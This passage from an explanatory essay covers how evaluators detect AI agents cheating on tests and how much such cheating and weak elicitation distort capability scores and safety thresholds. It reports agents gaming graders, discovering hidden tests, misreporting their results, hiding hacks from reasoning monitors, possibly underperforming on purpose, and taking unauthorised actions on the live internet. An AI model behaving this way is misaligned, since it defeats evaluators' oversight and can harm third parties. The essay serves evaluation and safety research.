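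If each scenario had only one variant, each model made 125 runs, and one run is 0.8 per cent of the total. The true rate could then be as high as 4.4 per cent, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but their lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is clear. Gray Swan also defines reward hacking broadly. In one scenario, for example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

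*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports different results for the same two Anthropic models on a different set of scenarios. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. Both sets of figures may be accurate. How often a model cheats depends on which shortcuts a test offers and how tempting they are, so a rate from one test isn't a fixed property of the model.

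### How METR reviews and re-scores runs

METR looks for cheating after the runs have finished. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. METR normally changes a pass to a failure if the agent clearly cheated.

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and reviewers confirmed that 14 were cheating. Human review was clearly necessary, because nearly half the flags were false alarms. METR also tested the monitor on known examples of cheating by other models, and it caught 95 per cent of them. That result is reassuring about familiar kinds of cheating, but the monitor could do worse on a new method.

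These few runs noticeably changed the time horizon, and the effect was much larger for later models. The table gives METR's 50 per cent horizons under each way of counting the cheating runs. The two GPT-5.4 figures come from a secondary source, gentic.news, so they deserve less confidence than the others.

| Model | Counted as failures | Left out | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 45 min | Not given | 3 h 48 min |
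| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | Not given | 13 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h | 71 h | Over 270 h |

The choice would change how GPT-5.4 ranks against Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours lies between GPT-5.4's two figures. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest estimate is about 24 times its lowest, a gap equal to roughly 20 months of progress if horizons double every 131 days. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness.

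The number of cheating runs only partly explains the wide range. Only five of METR's tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a few changed scores can greatly alter the slope of the fitted curve. The intervals are also wide, at 5 to 40 hours when cheating counts as failure and 13 to 11,400 hours when the cheating runs are left out.

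METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates for Sol as robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That judgment seems reasonable, but the horizon measurement contributed little to it.

### What a cheating run reveals about ability

Suppose an agent passes a share $a$ of its runs honestly and a share $c$ by cheating. Let $q$ be the chance that it would have succeeded in the cheating runs if no shortcut had been available. Its honest success rate would then be

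$$a+cq.$$

If an agent solves 40 per cent of tasks properly and passes another 20 per cent by cheating, its score depends on how the cheating is counted. Counting it as failure gives 40 per cent, which understates the agent's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting it as success gives 60 per cent, which overstates its ability if it could not have solved them all.

Leaving out the cheating runs gives an estimate of $a/(1-c)$, or 50 per cent in this example. This assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have done as well in those runs as it did in the others. An agent that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have done worse, while one that takes any shortcut it sees, even on tasks it could easily finish, might have done better. Leaving out runs can also remove the most useful evidence, and for Sol it left METR with no data on several long tasks.

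An evaluator can measure $q$ by repairing the flaw and running the task again. If there's no time for that, publishing one score that counts cheating as success and another that counts it as failure shows how much the choice affects the result. A company that wants finished work should count cheating as failure, because a false solution is useless to it. Someone trying to put an upper limit on what a model can do can't safely assume that $q$ is zero. Finding an exploit may also take considerable skill, and re-scoring the run as a failure gives no credit for it.

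Flawed tasks can also lower scores by making an agent fail unfairly. METR found seven problematic tasks in failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including some with ambiguous instructions and some that required access the agent didn't have. Removing them lengthened the final model's horizon by 28 per cent, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon grew by the same proportion, so the flaws had little effect on the comparison between the two models.

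METR calls this check highly biased because it examined only failures. It would miss a mistake that lets an agent pass too easily. Removing the seven tasks and counting the cheating runs as successes gives a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double METR's main estimate for the same model.

### Hidden tests and isolated graders

Hidden tests are a good defence against overfitting. An agent that has fitted its code to ten visible examples will probably fail on a hundred new ones if those cover cases the ten missed. This defence requires the tests to stay hidden, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed that an agent can sometimes find out about them. Any score returned during a run also reveals a little about the hidden tests, so an evaluator should limit how many scored submissions an agent can make.

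Isolating the grader makes it harder for the agent to read or alter. After the run ends, the harness can copy the agent's work to a separate computer and grade it there. This doesn't prevent the agent from overfitting or copying the answer from the web, and it doesn't correct a grader that measures the wrong thing. It would have made no difference in one of peralice's tests, which used a programming task with known flaws. Fable 5.2 tailored its solution to the test data and did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader measured.

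Cutting off the internet prevents most leaks of published answers, but not leaks from the model's training data. It also takes away documentation that a programmer would normally use, so the test measures something slightly different. Allowing only approved sites is a possible compromise, but an evaluator has to check that none of them contains the solutions.

Isolation also protects people outside the test. AISI gives agents open internet access in some cyber evaluations to see what an attacker could do with the agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July evaluation in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), counts 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 evaluation attempts on two challenges, none of which caused harm as far as AISI knows.

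### Reading the trajectories

A reviewer who reads the whole trajectory can catch cheating that the test's designers never anticipated. AISI checks transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. To its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results, but it can't be sure because undetected cheating is by definition unknown to it. Manual review is also slow. If a monitor flagged runs at the rate it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, people would have to examine about 70 runs in a test of 1,000.

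An agent's own account is poor evidence of whether it cheated. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their reasoning often contained no mention of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself when to reason in writing, rarely did so before actions that AISI classed as cheating. METR's 2025 results were more encouraging for complicated behaviour. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice. But a model may not need written reasoning for a shortcut that takes one simple command.

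Training can make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

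Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, from 100 to 126. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded fewer hacks even though the total had risen. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. It was a small run and not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa report that Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

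Reviewers therefore have to compare an agent's actions and finished work with what it reports, and they can still get this wrong. In peralice's tests, graders flagged some runs by Fable 5.2, and the flags at first looked like false alarms because the model's explanations seemed honest. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had reported in ways that mattered.

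### Clearer instructions

Some apparent cheating may come from unclear rules. The models AISI tested often described a prohibited action as allowed, which could be a misunderstanding. But METR concluded in 2025 that models knew users wouldn't want the behaviour and did it anyway. Both explanations probably apply to some cases. AISI also saw models consider in writing whether an action would be cheating and then take it, so clearer rules would not have prevented all of it.

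METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. In a quick experiment in a single environment, peralice added a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The findings are very tentative, according to peralice.

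The added line didn't prohibit anything or explain the task. If Fable 5.2 cheated less because the line indicated that its behaviour was being measured, it could cheat far less in an obvious test than in ordinary work. An evaluator can check for this by running the same tasks with and without such cues. A clear rule against shortcuts is still worth including, if only because it makes the remaining cases easier to classify, but evaluators still need to inspect the runs even when the cheating rate under that rule is low.

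## What can safety tests conclude from agent scores?

A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task in at least one set-up. If it fails, it might still succeed with a different harness, other tools or a larger budget than the evaluator used. Safety tests often have to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network, and a low score is not enough to show this.

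Let $s(\theta,\Sigma,b)$ be the success rate of weights $\theta$ with harness $\Sigma$ and budget $b$. What the weights can do is the best result across every set-up that someone might realistically use:

$$C(\theta)=\max_{\Sigma\in\mathcal S,\;b\le B}s(\theta,\Sigma,b).$$

A measured score can't exceed $C$, except through sampling error. The elicitation gap is $C-s$. A success with any harness in $\mathcal S$ sets a lower bound on $C$, but failures with one harness don't set an upper bound, because another harness might do better. The gap can be large. Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot.

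The choice of $\mathcal S$ and $B$ depends on who might misuse the model. A small criminal group with ordinary access can try different prompts and harnesses. Anyone who has the weights, whether stolen or published by the developer, can also retrain the model. Retraining changes $\theta$, so it needs a separate allowance on top of the elicitation gap.

Even for a single set-up, repeated failures don't prove that an agent can't do a task. If an agent fails all 100 independent runs of a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

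### A threshold, a score and a margin

Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve 60 per cent of a set of cyberattack tasks. The model solves 30 of 100 tasks in the company's test. To conclude that the model is below the threshold, the company has to allow for everything that could make the true figure higher.

| Item | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Measured score | 30 |
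| Sampling error on 100 tasks (one-sided 95% limit) | 8 |
| A better harness and a larger budget | 12 |
| New tools, stored notes and other improvements before the next test | 6 |
| Highest plausible score | 56 |

The total is below 60, so the company can reasonably say that the model has not reached the threshold, provided the allowances are right. With a margin of 26 points, any measured score of 34 or more should trigger stronger safeguards or further testing. If the allowance for harness and budget were 28 points, which is the gap between Opus's best and worst harnesses on the harder GAIA questions, the total would be 72, and the same test could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

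Adding the allowances is a simplification. A better harness may let the agent use budget it would otherwise waste, so a better harness and a larger budget together can add more than the sum of their separate effects. They can also add less, if their effects overlap. The company can measure the combined effect by testing its best harness with the largest budget it can afford.

The 12 is the hardest number to justify. One way to justify it is to have a separate team spend several weeks improving the agent and record the best score each week. If the score rises from 30 to 38 in the first two weeks and then barely changes, the team has probably found most of the improvements it will find, though someone else may still invent a better harness a year later. Effort also varies between models. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its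 original time-horizon paper and less on the others, and that METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. More work on the harness would not necessarily reveal this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

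### Projecting beyond the tested budget

Cerruti has proposed projecting scores to larger token budgets than the evaluator tested. The simplest version assumes that the score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens. AISI's hypothetical model scored 5 per cent with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of about 18 points per tenfold increase, so the projection for 500 million tokens is 48 per cent. If the threshold were 40 per cent, the measured score would be below it and the projected score would be above it.

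A straight line of this kind eventually passes 100 per cent, but real curves often flatten long before that, as they did on HealthBench. They can also stay flat at low budgets and then rise steeply once the agent has enough tokens to finish the task. A projection above the threshold is therefore a good reason to run a larger test, but one below it is weak evidence of safety. The projection accounts only for a larger budget, so testers must still add the allowance for a better harness.

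Published research offers less help in setting the allowances than its volume suggests. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 4,766 papers that evaluated language models. According to Starace, the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time of its evaluation on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier advanced about 15 points a year from 2024 to 2025, so the shortfall equals between eight and nine months of progress. This figure measures how far published claims trail the best available conditions, not the gap for a particular model, so adding 10.85 points to a test result would not reliably correct it. Still, a typical paper reporting that "language models cannot do this" may already be out of date when the evaluation is run.

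Model rankings are more robust than absolute scores. Ndzomga, also cited by Starace, compared 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks and found that the order of the models stayed stable while predictions of their absolute scores got worse. Stable rankings help a customer choose between models, but a safety threshold depends on the absolute score.

### What the rules ask for

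Three company frameworks and one European code cover most of the largest developers. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The table compares the 2025 versions.

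| Text | Elicitation and tools | When to test again | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Test models without safety mechanisms, and consider the harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting a realistic attacker could use | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation | Informal forecast of gains before the next full test |
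| OpenAI, April 2025 | Approximate what an adversary could extract, using the best available harnesses, the highest settings and versions that rarely refuse | For models and agents that substantially advance the frontier | Reassess after significant changes in deployment, such as opening a model to fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Seek to equip the model with suitable harnesses and other additions | Regularly, and more often if progress makes the safety buffer too small | The buffer lies between an alert threshold and the dangerous level |
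| EU Code, July 2025 | At least state-of-the-art elicitation, matching relevant attackers and the tools expected in use | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | A safety margin for poor elicitation and later gains; new tools or more inference compute can require an update |

The EU Code comes closest to the calculation above. It calls for a safety margin and lists poor elicitation and improvements after the assessment as reasons for one. It also notes that extra inference compute can change what a model can do. But neither the Code nor the OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts give a number for the margin, so two developers could report the same score, choose different margins and reach opposite conclusions while both following the rules.

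OpenAI's wording sets a high standard at the time of testing because it calls for the best harness available. It is less clear about what should happen if outsiders later build a better harness and OpenAI has changed nothing. Google DeepMind's buffer addresses that problem in principle, if the buffer is wide enough.

Numerical triggers for retesting have become less common. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed to re-evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic reorganised its policy in 2026 around periodic risk reports. Flexible schedules make sense when a harness can improve within weeks, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell when a company is late. The policies also change quickly. Anthropic lists three versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

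### Rules based on training compute

Under some laws, the amount of computation used to train a model determines whether it needs scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ and includes later fine-tuning in the total.

In his 2025 essay on inference scaling and AI governance, Ord argues that training-compute thresholds become less useful when ability also grows with the compute used on each task, because a model below the threshold can perform like one above it if given more compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with $3\times10^{24}$ operations, well below the European threshold, and a user adds a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The agent then performs like a model without a harness trained with $1.5\times10^{25}$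 operations, which is above the threshold, but the regulator has no new training run to inspect.

Ord distinguishes inference compute used after release from inference compute that a developer uses during training, for example to have a model work on problems at length and then train on the results. The use in training is easier to regulate. The European Commission's guidance counts computation used to generate training data, and a developer knows roughly how much it has used. There is no such total after release, because each user decides how much compute to use on each task.

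Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds were only meant as a filter. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for using training compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models to determine what precautions they need. A regulator can learn how much compute a model will use before the model exists, and the threshold spares small developers from expensive evaluations. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based partly on the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

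Cost limits the problem to some extent. If a model needs a thousand times the usual inference compute to do something dangerous, only a few wealthy users can afford it. However, some harms require only one success, and the price of a given ability has been falling quickly.

The filter argument is persuasive for choosing which developers to examine first, but it doesn't support treating models below the threshold as safe. A filter only works if it misses few dangerous cases, and better harnesses and cheaper inference both increase the number it misses. A limit on inference compute would be hard to enforce, particularly for models whose weights anyone can download. It would be more practical to also require a new assessment when a developer releases a much better harness or raises the budgets it offers.

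### When task scores run out

A task-based test stops being informative when models solve nearly all its tasks. This has already happened to the tests Anthropic used to judge whether its models could automate AI research. By its February 2026 risk report, the company was relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all had given the same answer, up to 17 per cent of staff could have disagreed, at 95 per cent confidence.

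METR (2026) reviewed that report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the number of respondents, the framing and the choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion from the report alone. But it agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, because evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do it.

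Anthropic had the same difficulty in its August report. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic still judged that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's own policy uses it as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the version of the policy effective from July. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Neither condition includes a benchmark score. The threshold is based on AI's effect on progress, and Anthropic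 can act before that effect arrives if it expects it.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October looking for direct evidence of this effect, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

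METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
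| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump with the release of Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who tested only released models would have missed this evidence.

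METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck holding back progress. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so the acceleration came from people and AI working together. The assessment is therefore evidence of what AI can do when people work with it, rather than of full autonomy.

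### What the public cannot check

Anthropic said it redacted much of METR's evidence because it contained confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can see METR's conclusion and some of the benchmark analysis, but not the main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. The assessment does not meet that standard, although METR did list what it had seen but couldn't publish. The redactions are a bigger problem for the 80 per cent figure than for the doubling, because the public can at least examine the index.

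In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares Anthropic's public August report with the private version METR read. The public report put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to the threshold.

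The attribution to AI is also open to challenge. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the computing power used to train the final model, which METR ruled out as an explanation. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour $L$ and research compute $R$:

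$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}R^{0.45}.$$

If $L$ and $R$ grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent, which is roughly how Tadepalli can arrive at a figure below half. But if AI's help was the reason for buying the extra compute, AI was still a cause of the whole increase. The dispute is partly about what "due to AI" should mean, and Anthropic's second condition doesn't settle that meaning.

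Cotra uses a similar model to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. She reckons software progress has to be two to three times as fast to double overall progress if training compute grows as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. She settles on about ten times to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Staff informally reported about twelve. The required speed-up is smaller if research compute also grew, as Tadepalli thinks. In his model, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if research compute stays the same, but only 2.5 times if both grow together.

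An earlier attempt to infer the speed-up from output shows why the internal data were useful. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

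### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's position changed within days of METR's assessment. In early November, it said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a new filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document released the day before had said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. These statements are compatible because the new filing concerned where the research is heading rather than a particular model.

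Based on the evidence in METR's assessment, Cotra thinks the early warning threshold had already been crossed. METR is more cautious in its formal review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

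These figures don't show whether progress had doubled. The estimate is 1.9, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's comparison period may not match the "fastest sustained rate" in the policy. Whether a company has to act therefore depends on the burden of proof. If it must show that it is still below the threshold, the top of the interval has to be under 2, so it would have to act on these figures. If it must act only once the threshold has certainly been crossed, it could wait until the bottom of the interval rose above 2. The first rule is more cautious and makes sense for an early warning, for the same reason that the cyberattack example included a safety margin.

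Directly measuring how much models speed up a company's research avoids much of the elicitation problem, because the company's staff are already trying hard to get useful work out of the models. But a change in the pace of research becomes visible only after the models have been contributing for months, whereas a task-based test can give warning before anyone uses an ability.

### Low risk because of limited ability

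A model can be low-risk because it lacks a dangerous ability, because safeguards would stop it, or because it would not try to cause harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined which of these reasons supported Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. In their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

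The reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

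A judgment that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can be wrong for any of the reasons in the worked example, including an underpowered harness, a small budget and a model that deliberately underperforms. The judgment also goes out of date as new models are developed. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a safety margin that would once have lasted a year lasts about six months. After that, the company has to show either that the new models still lack the dangerous abilities or that its safeguards would work against models that have them.
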